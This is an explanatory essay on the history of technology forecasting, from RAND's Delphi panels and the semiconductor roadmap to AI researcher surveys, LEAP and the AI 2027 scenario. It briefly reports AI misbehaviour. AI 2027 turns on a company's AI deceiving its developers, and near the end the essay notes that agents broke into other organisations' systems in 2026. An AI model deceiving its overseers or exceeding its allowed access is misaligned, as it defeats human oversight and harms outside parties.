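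Before the pauses, deliberate slowing appeared mostly in stories. *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, has two endings, which split when the leading company finds evidence that its AI is deceiving it and must decide whether to slow down. A line fitted to records projects only one outcome, so it can't show that choice.

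## Expert panels: Delphi and its successors

Trend extrapolation needs a series of past measurements, but in the early 1960s no such series existed for much of what planners wanted to know. There were no household robots or machines that could pass intelligence tests, for example, so nobody could plot their progress. RAND's researchers put such questions to Delphi panels.

### The procedure

Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, lists three features of the Delphi method: anonymous answers, feedback between rounds and a statistical group forecast. The forecast is normally the median answer, so the panel members don't have to negotiate a common text.

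RAND's researchers chose these features to avoid the faults of committees. Among these faults, Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, list specious persuasion, reluctance to abandon an opinion stated in public, and the tendency to follow the majority. They also wanted panel members to see one another's reasons, in case an expert had overlooked something or dismissed it too quickly.

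In the first Delphi trial, in 1951, seven experts imagined themselves as Soviet planners and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce American arms production by a set amount. Dalkey and Helmer published the results in 1963. The highest initial estimate was about 100 times the lowest, but after five questionnaires it was only about twice the lowest. Nobody could check the answer, so the trial gave evidence that the procedure produces agreement, but not that the agreed answer was correct.

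### One item, round by round

Gordon and Helmer's study was far more ambitious. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of the 82, 35 worked at RAND, 7 were RAND consultants and 40 had no connection with it. The respondents included 37 engineers and physical scientists but only 9 social scientists, although one panel dealt with population and another with the prevention of war. The science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were among the outsiders.

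Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 people returned each one. The first asked the science panel to name inventions that the world urgently needed and could achieve within 50 years, which produced a list of 49. The second asked for the probability that each invention would arrive in each of several periods up to 2013, after 2013, or never. The organisers worked out the year by which each person thought the invention had an even chance of existing. Someone who gave 20% to the years before 1980 and 30% to the 1980s, for example, reached 50% in 1990. The organisers took the median and quartiles of these years.

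They judged that the panel already agreed well enough on 10 of the 49 items, and chose 17 others to pursue, including one on drugs that change personality. In the third questionnaire, they described the panel's opinion on each of the 17 and asked people who disagreed for their reasons. In the fourth, they printed the majority's date beside the minority's reasons and asked everyone to estimate again.

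| Questionnaire | What it asked about | Median | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Popular use of personality control drugs | 2050 | 1984–2050 |
| Third | Widespread, socially accepted use of non-narcotic ones | 2000 | 1980–2033 |
| Fourth | Widespread, widely accepted use of non-narcotic drugs, other than alcohol, to produce specific changes in personality | 1983 | 1980–2000 |

The interquartile range shrank from 66 years to 20, and the median moved forward by 67 years. Gordon and Helmer did not claim that the panel had reached 1983 by reasoning. They had changed the wording each time, and the membership had also changed, so they could only conjecture that sharper questions had narrowed the ranges. They were even less certain why the median had moved.

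The rewording doesn't easily explain the shift to earlier dates, because each new version added conditions. Widely accepted use of a particular kind of drug can't come before popular use of such drugs in general, so a narrower question should have produced later dates. Perhaps the new wording reminded people of tranquillisers, which were already selling well. The 2050 in the first row is also imprecise. The form's last dated period ended in 2013, so the figure probably just means "after 2013".

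The panel's reasons don't explain the shift either. The only minority argument on the fourth questionnaire was for a later date, on the grounds that research on such drugs had barely begun and public hostility would delay their use, yet the answers moved earlier. The questionnaire also gave the majority's view as "by 2000", and the upper quartile moved from 2033 to that year. An item on the chemical correction of inherited defects had the same date printed beside it. Its median stayed at 2000 while the interquartile range narrowed from 26 years to 20.

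Many of the people whose answers produced the final medians had not answered every questionnaire. Fewer than one in ten members of the science panel answered all four, and nearly half answered only one. The organisers also accepted answers from volunteers on other panels. Some of the apparent change in opinion may therefore be due to changes in who answered.

Ranges nevertheless typically narrowed in the study, and across all the repeated questions the final interquartile range was about five-eighths as wide as the original. The final range was about as long as the time until the event, so an event that the panel expected in 2000, 36 years away, typically had quartiles of 1988 and 2024. Respondents who gave a date by which they thought an event 50% likely also gave a date by which they were 90% sure of it, which was typically 1.8 times as far away.

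Events between rounds, as well as feedback, could change a panel's answers. The panel on war estimated the probability of a major war in June 1963 and again in January 1964. No one who answered both times raised their estimate for the next ten years, and the typical cut was a fifth. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to events in the intervening months. When rounds are months apart, an organiser can't easily separate the effect of feedback from the effect of news.

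The weapons panel gave two dates for each system, one assuming that current policy continued and one assuming that the government started a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, the panel expected a crash programme to cut the wait by at least half. When members had to allow for the chance of such a programme themselves, their dates varied more. A trend line labelled "if Congress continues to pay" would separate the technical question from the political one in the same way.

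### Machines that score above 150

The automation panel also considered machine intelligence. Its second questionnaire included an item on computers becoming "the most significant intelligence on earth", which at least a quarter of respondents thought would never happen. The organisers then replaced this item with one about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median forecast was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. In the last questionnaire, the organisers explained that "comprehends" meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000.

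This time a minority had argued for an earlier date because they expected researchers to solve general pattern recognition within twenty years. The median moved their way, but the definition had become easier to meet at the same time, so it is again impossible to tell whether the argument or the new definition caused the shift. The new definition was clearer but much narrower than the original idea, since a program that could only take tests could meet it.

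The panels disagreed more about joining people to machines. The science panel's median date for a direct link between a human brain and a computer was 2020, with quartiles of 1990 and "never". The automation panel's median was 2010, with quartiles of 1985 and 2600. Gordon and Helmer admitted that some of their colleagues' ideas had surprised them, including the idea of computers as "colleagues" rather than servants.

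The panels were sometimes cautious. The population panel's whole interquartile range lay below a simple extension of past growth. Its members expected the world to have about 8 billion people by 2100. Bauman's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* calculates that this was about 80 years too late.

One panellist pointed out that publishing a forecast may change the outcome. Gordon and Helmer replied with a short mathematical argument. Let f(x) be the probability of an event after someone announces that its probability is x. A forecaster needs a value for which f(x) = x, and at least one always exists if f is continuous. Suppose a warning of war makes governments more careful, so that f(x) = 0.6 − 0.5x. Announcing 60% would cut the true probability to 30%, but announcing 40% would make it 40%, so that forecast would be correct. It is therefore logically possible for a forecast to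 take account of its own effects. They conceded that respondents might still shade their answers to influence events.

### Sackman's attack and the replies

Ten years later RAND published a much harsher judgement of its own method. In *Delphi Assessment*, a report for the Air Force, Sackman (1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated "in principle and probably in practice". He thought it might have some value as an informal way to prompt ideas. For anything more, he wanted users to work with social scientists trained in psychological measurement, and to stop using Delphi until experiments had established its principles.

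Sackman judged Delphi by the standards psychologists set for their own tests, which require the author to try out the questions, remove ambiguous ones and check whether the results are repeatable. Delphi's organisers rarely did this, and Sackman thought they were collecting snap reactions to vague questions. Gordon and Helmer had already conceded much of this. They suspected that most of their questions were ambiguous, and one respondent had complained that people who agreed about every aspect of the technology could still give opposite answers because they had read the question differently.

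His second criticism was of the word "expert". Organisers chose their panels without a stated rule, and readers trusted the result because experts had produced it. About half of the 1964 respondents had ties to RAND, and each panel's questions covered too much ground for anyone to know all of it well. Gordon and Helmer suggested that respondents rate their own competence on each question, but this would help only if people who know more also rate themselves higher.

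Sackman's most serious charge was that Delphi manufactures agreement. The 1964 questionnaires asked people to justify an estimate only if it fell outside the range most of the panel had given, so the easiest way to finish was to move inside it. Gordon and Helmer accepted that feedback exerts "anonymous social pressure", though they thought it milder than the pressure in a meeting. They also regretted not pressing the minority harder for its reasons. If pressure explains why the estimates narrowed, a narrow final range mostly reflects the members' willingness to conform, and a planner who treats it as a sign of certainty will be misled.

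Linstone's journal printed several replies in 1975. Joseph Coates, in *In Defense of Delphi*, argued that Sackman had missed the point, because people turn to Delphi for deliberate judgement on problems that science can't yet handle. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many studies were poor but objected to condemning the method for how people had used it. Murray Turoff had already proposed the policy Delphi, a version that sets out opposing views instead of seeking agreement.

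Coates's reply is reasonable if the aim is to make a group think about a problem, but it is little help to anyone who wants to use 1983 or 1990 as a date. Goldschmidt's is stronger, but it needs evidence that a well-run Delphi predicts better than simpler methods. There was more such evidence than Sackman's conclusion suggests. In the spring and summer of 1968, RAND had run extensive experiments on group judgement, using questions with known answers. More often than not, anonymous feedback made the groups' estimates more accurate and face-to-face discussion made them less accurate.

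Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed later experiments in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of individual answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. The experiments support the claim that feedback improves estimates, but they hardly test whether specialists can predict the date of an invention decades ahead, because many used students and general-knowledge questions.

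### LEAP, the newest AI panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the most elaborate panel on AI so far. It started in 2025 with 339 experts, made up of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people from policy organisations and think tanks. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. The institute plans to send out a new set of questions every month for three years, and it asks respondents to explain their forecasts.

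In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at all kinds of mental work. To qualify, a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute published these figures in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

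People quoting the date can easily leave out the condition that AGI arrives at all. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives at all, gives it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which happens after 2050. How long after depends on how the forecast spreads probability over the years. The calculation is exact for one person but only approximate for the panel, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers.

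Sackman would probably have approved of how precisely the question describes the required performance. But no test covers every non-physical occupation, so the institute will settle the question by what most of the panel says at the time. With the Gordon–Helmer panel's IQ item, anyone could have checked whether a machine had scored above 150, but a high score wouldn't have established much. LEAP's question is closer to what people want to know, but its members must forecast their colleagues' future opinions as well as the technology.

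### Half a century of surveys

Surveys of AI researchers date back to at least the early 1970s. After a lecture, the British computer scientist Donald Michie asked his audience when computers would reach adult human intelligence, and he published the answers in 1973. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, reports that he took the survey in 1972 and that 63 people answered. They apparently chose from five options, and the median choice was fifty years, or 2022.

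Nearly three-quarters of Michie's respondents chose fifty years or more, which doesn't fit the early field's reputation for wild optimism. Grace notes that later surveys typically gave medians of thirty to forty years. But Michie offered so few options that some people who believed in thirty-five years may have rounded up to fifty. He ran one round and gave no feedback, so only the lecture his respondents had just heard could have drawn them towards a common answer.

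The first Delphi-style study of AI also dates from 1973. Oscar Firschein and Martin Fischler of Lockheed, with Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum of the Stanford Research Institute, asked AI researchers about products that might come out of their work, such as automatic medical diagnosis, and when these products would appear. A survey on human-level AI is also credited to Firschein and Coles in one database of predictions, but Grace noticed that it appears to be a duplicate of Michie's, which their paper mentions.

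Grace went on to lead the AI Impacts surveys, which used a large sample instead of a small panel. The first, in 2016, went to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 people answered. The late 2023 survey covered six publication venues and had the 2,778 respondents already mentioned, about 15% of those invited. Each person answered once and saw no summary of other people's answers.

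The 2023 survey's best-known result is an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, compared with 2060 in the previous year's survey. The term means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The surveys also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the 2023 answer was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the two dates are 69 years apart, although both questions concern what is feasible, not what employers adopt.

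AI Impacts could measure the effect of wording because it randomly assigned respondents to different versions of a question. Gordon and Helmer had changed their wording between rounds, so they could not separate its effect from that of feedback. Some AI Impacts respondents gave the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while others gave the probability after a fixed number of years. The second group gave later forecasts. The median probability given for extinction was 5% when the question was about AI in general and 10% when it was about people's failure to control AI, although the second event is a special case of the first.

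These experiments address part of Sackman's complaint about untested questions, but the results are discouraging. If a change of wording moves the date by decades, many respondents probably had no settled forecast before they read the question. Reports that give 2047 as AI researchers' forecast should therefore also give 2116.

The forecast date also depends on how the answers are combined. Gordon and Helmer took the median of the individual 50% dates. AI Impacts fits a probability curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. Suppose one of three researchers gives a 90% chance by 2040 and the other two give 40%. The average is 57%, so the averaged forecast passes 50% before 2040, but the median 50% date is after 2040 because two of the three researchers have dates after 2040. Both methods are legitimate, but a forecaster who compares a date from one with a date from the other may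 mistake the difference for a change of opinion.

The size of the sample is less valuable than it looks. If each expert's error has a typical size σ, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average of n experts is

σ·√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If experts' errors are independent (ρ = 0), the error of their average approaches zero as the panel grows. But people who attend the same conferences and read the same papers are unlikely to make independent errors. Suppose one expert is typically wrong by 20 years (σ) and the correlation between experts' errors (ρ) is 0.25. The average of 15 experts would then typically be wrong by about 11 years, and the average of 2,778 by 10. A survey organiser with 15 respondents would therefore gain more from adding people who think differently than from adding thousands who think like them.

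In the 2016 survey, respondents from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years and those from North America in 74. Neither group is obviously more expert, and the combined date depends on how many of each happened to reply.

### Panels that argue

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) is the study that follows Delphi most closely, though it collected research priorities instead of dates. The organisers invited 32 people with experience in economics, technological forecasting, AI forecasting or planning exercises, and 15 took part. The first questionnaire had four open questions, including which problems AI forecasters should work on and by what methods. The organisers merged similar answers, grouped them by theme and sent the summary back for comment. In the second round, 12 of the 15 rated each proposed question and method from 1 to 5 for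 importance and feasibility.

Participants ranked working out how to validate forecasts, including those whose outcome is only partly known, among their highest priorities. They thought statistical methods more promising than expert judgement, but saw value in combining the two. The organisers considerably influenced the result, because they wrote the summary and ordered the topics by how much interest they thought participants had shown. Participants rated each item only once and saw the group's ideas but never its scores, so they were under no pressure to move towards a median but had no chance to correct a hasty rating.

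The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022 to test whether argument could bring superforecasters and subject experts closer to agreement. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast alone, then in teams drawn from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading what another team had written. The organisers paid participants for accuracy on questions that would soon have answers and for persuasive explanations.

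Ezra Karger and colleagues' *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reported that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Both groups' estimates barely changed over four months of discussion.

The opposite happened in 1964, and the difference in procedure may be part of the reason. Gordon and Helmer's respondents saw a majority date and could easily move towards it. The tournament's participants saw full arguments from people they had reason to distrust, on a subject where many already held firm views. The subjects also differed, since presumably hardly anyone in 1964 cared deeply about when a personality drug would arrive. So the tournament doesn't prove that the earlier agreement came from social pressure. But if exchanging reasons were enough to bring experts together, the tournament should have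 produced much more agreement than it did.

The two groups also disagreed about when AGI would arrive. In the tournament, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written influentially about the dangers of advanced AI, was to decide whether it had. Superforecasters gave a 21% chance that he would say so by 2050, and AI experts gave 46%. In LEAP's 2026 results, the superforecasters' median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, is 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. If they share the experts' 80% chance that it arrives this century, they now give it about a 40% chance by 2047, roughly double the earlier figure. The definitions and the people differ, but a change that large probably reflects the AI systems released in between, which seem to have shifted superforecasters' views when the tournament's four months of argument had not.

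The tournament and LEAP also address Sackman's complaint about expertise more directly than the older panels did. The institute puts the same questions to specialists, superforecasters and, in LEAP's case, the public, so it can check whether specialists forecast more accurately. It has to wait for the outcomes, which may take decades for the most important questions, and until then readers have no agreed way to choose between the specialists' forecasts and the superforecasters'.

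### What remains of Delphi

The designs compare as follows.

| Panel | People answering | Rounds | What members saw before answering again | Group result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and Helmer | 82 on six panels | 4 | Majority dates and minority reasons | Median and quartiles |
| Michie | 63 | 1 | Nothing | Number choosing each option |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 1 | Nothing | Average of fitted curves |
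| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 15, then 12 | 2 | Summary of written ideas | Average ratings |
| Persuasion tournament | 169 | 4 stages | Arguments and forecasts of other participants | Median |
| LEAP | 339 experts and 60 superforecasters at its launch | Monthly | No summary for revising the same answer | Median and spread |

Almost all AI forecasting exercises keep two of Dalkey's features. They collect separate answers without publishing who gave which, and they combine the answers into a statistic. The large surveys leave out the feedback, whether or not their organisers had Delphi in mind. LEAP may ask its panel the same question again months later, but it does this to measure how opinion changes with events. It doesn't send members the group's median and ask them to reconsider.

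Without feedback, respondents feel no pressure to agree, so the spread of their answers better reflects how much they disagree. But an expert who has misread a question or forgotten an obvious obstacle never finds out. Rowe and Wright's review suggests that omitting feedback loses some accuracy, at least on questions with known answers. An organiser could keep most of the benefit of feedback by sending back the reasons without the median, and by asking everyone, including those near the middle, to justify their answers.

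Metaculus shows forecasters the group's answer, as Delphi did, in a form that RAND foresaw. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, found questionnaires cumbersome and expected that within a few years each expert could have a console linked to a computer, which would calculate the group's answer and return it. Metaculus does this in seconds. The site hides the combined forecast for a while after a question opens, so the earliest forecasters answer independently. Later forecasters can see the group's figure before entering their own.

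## Roadmaps and dated scenarios

A roadmap is a dated sequence of technical targets that organisations use to plan and coordinate their work. Members of a Delphi panel could predict when an invention would arrive without helping to build it, but the people who draw up a roadmap usually expect to build the technology, pay for it or sell the tools. The dates therefore record what the participants intend as well as what they expect. If enough of them act on a date, they may meet it partly because it was published.

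### The semiconductor roadmap

By the late 1980s American chipmakers were losing ground to Japanese competitors. In 1987 fourteen of them formed a research consortium, Sematech, and the Defense Department paid about half its costs. In 1992 the industry's trade association gathered engineers from chipmakers, equipment suppliers, universities and government laboratories to agree on what the industry would need over the next fifteen years. Gordon Moore chaired the committee that began the work. American editions of the resulting roadmap followed in 1994 and 1997, and the industries of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan took part from 1999.

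The engineers started from Moore's law. In each new generation they aimed to shrink the features on a chip to about 0.7 of their previous width, which cut the area of each transistor to about half (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.49) and let a chip of the same size hold twice as many. Working groups then calculated what every other part of the process would need by the time each generation was due, such as finer lenses, purer chemicals and thinner wires. They put these requirements in tables and coloured each cell white if manufacturers already had a solution, yellow if they knew of one, and red if nobody did. Engineers called the stretch where a table turned red the "red brick wall", and researchers could use it to find problems worth solving.

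Suppliers needed these dates because none of them could make a chip alone. A company that finished a new printing machine two years before anyone had a light-sensitive coating for it would earn nothing from it until then. A shared schedule let each company invest on the assumption that the others were doing the same.

The schedule also sped up development. The 1994 edition put the 130-nanometre generation in 2004, the 1997 edition moved it to 2003 and the 1999 edition to 2002. Manufacturers reached it in 2001. Each company could assume that its rivals would meet the published date, so it tried to be earlier.

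The industry missed other targets. The 2001 edition projected that clock speeds, the rates at which processors take their basic steps, would exceed 10 gigahertz by 2010. Processors in ordinary computers still ran below 4 gigahertz that year, because faster chips produced more heat than anyone could cheaply remove. In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to aim for production trials in 2012 on silicon wafers 450 millimetres across, which have 2.25 times the area of the 300-millimetre wafers then in use. Equipment makers would have had to pay for much of the development and doubted that they would earn the money back. No chipmaker has put the larger wafers into production.

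The roadmap ended in 2016. M. Mitchell Waldrop's article in *Nature* that February, *The Chips Are Down for Moore's Law*, reported that the last edition would no longer put Moore's law at its centre. Phone makers and data centres now wanted different things from chips. The cost of a leading factory had also reduced the number of companies making the most advanced chips from more than twenty around 2000 to a handful, which had less reason to share their plans. Daniel Reed, a computer scientist Waldrop interviewed, bet that cost would stop the industry before physical limits did.

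### Forecasts that change the outcome

In 1964, when a panellist raised the problem that a forecast can affect its own outcome, Gordon and Helmer gave two examples. A forecast could be self-fulfilling: if a trusted person announced that the economy was in excellent condition, business confidence might rise and improve the economy. It could also be self-defeating: if someone announced that the United States was about to lose the race to the Moon, Americans might redouble their efforts and win it. Gordon and Helmer firmly denied that publishing their own panels' answers could have any such effect.

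In their mathematical reply, described earlier, a forecast x stays correct after publication if f(x) = x. They noted that a self-defeating forecast has exactly one such value and a self-fulfilling one has at least one. It may have several. Suppose that announcing a probability x that a chip generation will arrive on time makes the true probability

f(x) = 0.1 + 2.4x² − 1.6x³.

If the industry announces 15%, suppliers hold back and the true chance is about 15%. If it announces 85%, they invest and the true chance is about 85%. Both forecasts are accurate, although the engineers and the physics are the same. A 50% forecast would also be accurate, but it is unstable. If the industry announced 60%, the chance would rise to 62%, and repeated announcements would push it towards 85%. The industry therefore has good reason to publish the optimistic forecast.

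Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, argued more broadly in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) and *Knowing Machines* (1996) that a steady technological trend persists partly because engineers and their sponsors believe it will. They set their goals by it, and anyone who falls behind it looks like a failure. His main evidence came from inertial navigation, which works out a vehicle's position from its own movements. The typical miss of nuclear missiles shrank from more than a mile around 1960 to roughly a hundred metres in the 1980s. Airlines used the same basic technology but needed only moderate accuracy, so their suppliers worked on making the instruments cheaper and more reliable instead. A forecaster who extended the missile trend to airliners would have been wrong, although the same physics applied to both.

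Moore's law fits this account less neatly, because the number of components on a chip had been growing exponentially for about thirty years before the industry wrote its first roadmap. MacKenzie's argument requires only belief, not a formal document, and chipmakers had known Moore's chart since 1965. But the 62 technologies that Nagy and his colleagues studied included many ordinary chemicals whose costs also fell fairly steadily, without a famous law to aim at. Clock speeds are stronger evidence that belief isn't enough. Chipmakers published targets for density and speed in the same document, and they met the density targets but missed the speed targets by a factor of about three. Belief can help an industry reach a target sooner, but only if the target is physically possible and somebody will pay for it.

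### Kahn's scenarios

Herman Kahn, a physicist who became a nuclear strategist at RAND, had no trend to extend because nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so he used scenarios. Mitchell, in *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist*, credits him with refining the scenario into a planning tool after the Second World War. Kahn left RAND and helped found the Hudson Institute in 1961.

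Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* defines a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. The analyst follows the events to a point where the outcome depends on somebody's choice, then explores each branch. Working through details forces analysts to face questions they could avoid in a general discussion, and the result can stand in for missing historical cases. Critics had complained that scenarios might be dangerously unrealistic. The institute replied that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device". Analysts should aim for plausible scenarios but not limit themselves to those that seem likely, because real events often look implausible beforehand.

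RAND's social scientists also used games to work out what people might do. In the mid-1950s they divided specialists into teams representing governments, gave them an invented crisis and let each team respond to the others' moves.

For longer periods, Kahn started from trends. He and Anthony Wiener set out the method in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the journal *Daedalus* reporting the work of a commission on which Kahn sat. They listed thirteen long-term trends, including urbanisation and economic growth, and extended them into a "surprise-free" projection, from which they drew up a "standard world" and several variations. By "surprise-free" they meant that the projected future would be less surprising than any other single one, though readers could still expect surprises.

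Commission members also discussed how forecasts affect policy. Fred Iklé, a strategist, added a third category, self-defeating social engineering, to the usual two kinds of prophecy. He said that forecasters in the late 1940s had persuaded the US government to act against the spread of nuclear weapons, and that the result was Atoms for Peace, a programme of civilian nuclear aid that helped to spread them. Harold Orlans answered that nothing could have delayed the spread by more than a year or two. Kahn thought that forecasters who recommend a policy bear more responsibility for mistakes than those who merely describe a future, and that they should recheck their advice for ways it might backfire.

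### *AI 2027* as a scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, and by January 2027 three times as fast. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to slow down even though a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

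The AI 2027 team wrote its scenario one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of companies and governments, and collected comments from more than 100 people. It first wrote the ending it found most plausible, in which the company races on, and then a more hopeful one from the same starting point. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, praises the scenario but calls the racing ending the only realistic path and the other an exercise in hope.

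The branching and the games resemble Kahn's methods, but the AI Futures team state that their goal is predictive accuracy, whereas the Hudson Institute disclaimed prediction. The team wanted to be concrete enough for readers to check years later who had been right, as others have since begun to do. They were less confident about what came after 2026. Up to the end of that year, they relied heavily on extending straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. Beyond that, the story depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which they estimated with a separate numerical model. They thought the changes of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

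Adding steps to a scenario can make it more convincing, even though it makes the scenario less probable. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of following from the ones before it, the whole sequence has a chance of about 11%. At a forecasting congress in 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professionals for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high, although an invasion of Poland was only one of the ways a break in relations could come about.

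Even the title of *AI 2027* is easy to misread. In a note added in November 2025, its authors explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI but their median dates were somewhat later, so they thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027. The most likely year can come well before the median when the remaining probability is spread thinly over decades.

*AI 2027* says in a footnote that it is not an attempt to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and adds, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". The footnote is quoted in a comment on *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. But the scenario's writers can't control whether it makes that future more or less likely. An official who finishes the story worried about losing control of AI may want to slow down, while one worried about China may want to speed up. In the interview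 in which he mentioned having read it, JD Vance was asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he did not know, partly because China might not pause as well.

### From prediction to plan

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that it calls a recommendation and not a prediction. The subtitle describes it as a "Plan A". In the scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the team had been deliberately optimistic and assumed that the government would follow its recommendations.

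Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, sets out the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, the two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. The team estimates that inspectors could account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In the early 2030s both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause once AI systems are about as able as the most gifted people, and use those systems to work on making stronger ones safe.

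The plan has the form of a roadmap, with dates, targets and a reason for each step. It also sets a minimum pace, because arms control treaties tend to collapse after a decade or two and an agreement that took fifty years would probably fail before it was complete. The chipmakers who wrote the semiconductor roadmap could carry it out themselves, but the AI Futures Project needs two rival governments to adopt its schedule. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen and his co-authors want the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown". Until the two governments agree, readers can judge whether the plan is feasible but have no reason to treat 2040 as a forecast.

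### Company targets

AI companies control the work their own targets describe. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and warned that it might fail completely to meet these goals. On 6 September 2026 the company announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first target. It defined the intern as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

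OpenAI met the date to the month, but it also wrote the definition, chose the tasks and measured the results. By its own figures, discussed earlier, agents completed 35% of research tasks lasting four to eight hours. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that more than half of those successes still needed human intervention. A system can do some tasks that take days and still fail most that take an afternoon, so the claim may be true even if the system is not what most people would call an "intern". By contrast, competitors could check a chipmaker's claim to have reached 130 nanometres by buying the chip and examining it under a microscope.

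The March 2028 date is best read as evidence of where OpenAI will put its researchers and computers. It also gives the company a reason to keep going when something goes wrong, but OpenAI's pause in training later that September suggests that the target doesn't override every other concern. OpenAI can miss the date or relax its definition of an automated researcher, and no outside body will decide which it has done.

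The predicted dates also support one another. *AI 2027* opens by citing predictions from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that AGI will arrive within five years. Investors who find those predictions credible pay for larger training runs, and forecasters then extend trend charts that include the results.

### Do the charts change decisions?

Laboratories plan with trend lines from their own experiments. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI described predicting some of the model's results from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. A company that can do this has a much better reason to pay for a large run. There is less evidence that public charts influence investment. Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's chart has "presumably" convinced many people of AI's future investment returns, but they cite no investor.

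Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, charted trends in compute and algorithms in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) and argued that they made it strikingly plausible that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He then started an investment fund with the same name, which had raised more than $1.5 billion by 2025. His case shows that such a forecast can attract investment, though the fund is tiny compared with what technology companies spend on data centres.

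There is better evidence for an effect on calls to slow down. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR's chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders, before the subject reached American front pages in summer 2026. They also cite a comparison of the chart with the Keeling curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that helped guide climate policy. The companies that stopped training that summer, however, did so after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

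The same chart can therefore encourage both investment and opposition to it. Gordon and Helmer's f(x) could slope up or down, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### Who pays for forecasts

The agencies that paid for Cold War forecasts often stood to gain from particular answers. In the clearest case, in mid-1961, Air Force intelligence believed that the Soviet Union had more than a hundred long-range missile launchers ready, while the Army and Navy thought it had only a few. Satellite photographs soon showed that the lower estimates were right. A Soviet lead would have justified expanding the American missile and bomber forces, most of which the Air Force operated, and the other two services competed with it for money. This does not prove that any analyst lied, since the data were poor and each service could sincerely find its own assumptions reasonable.

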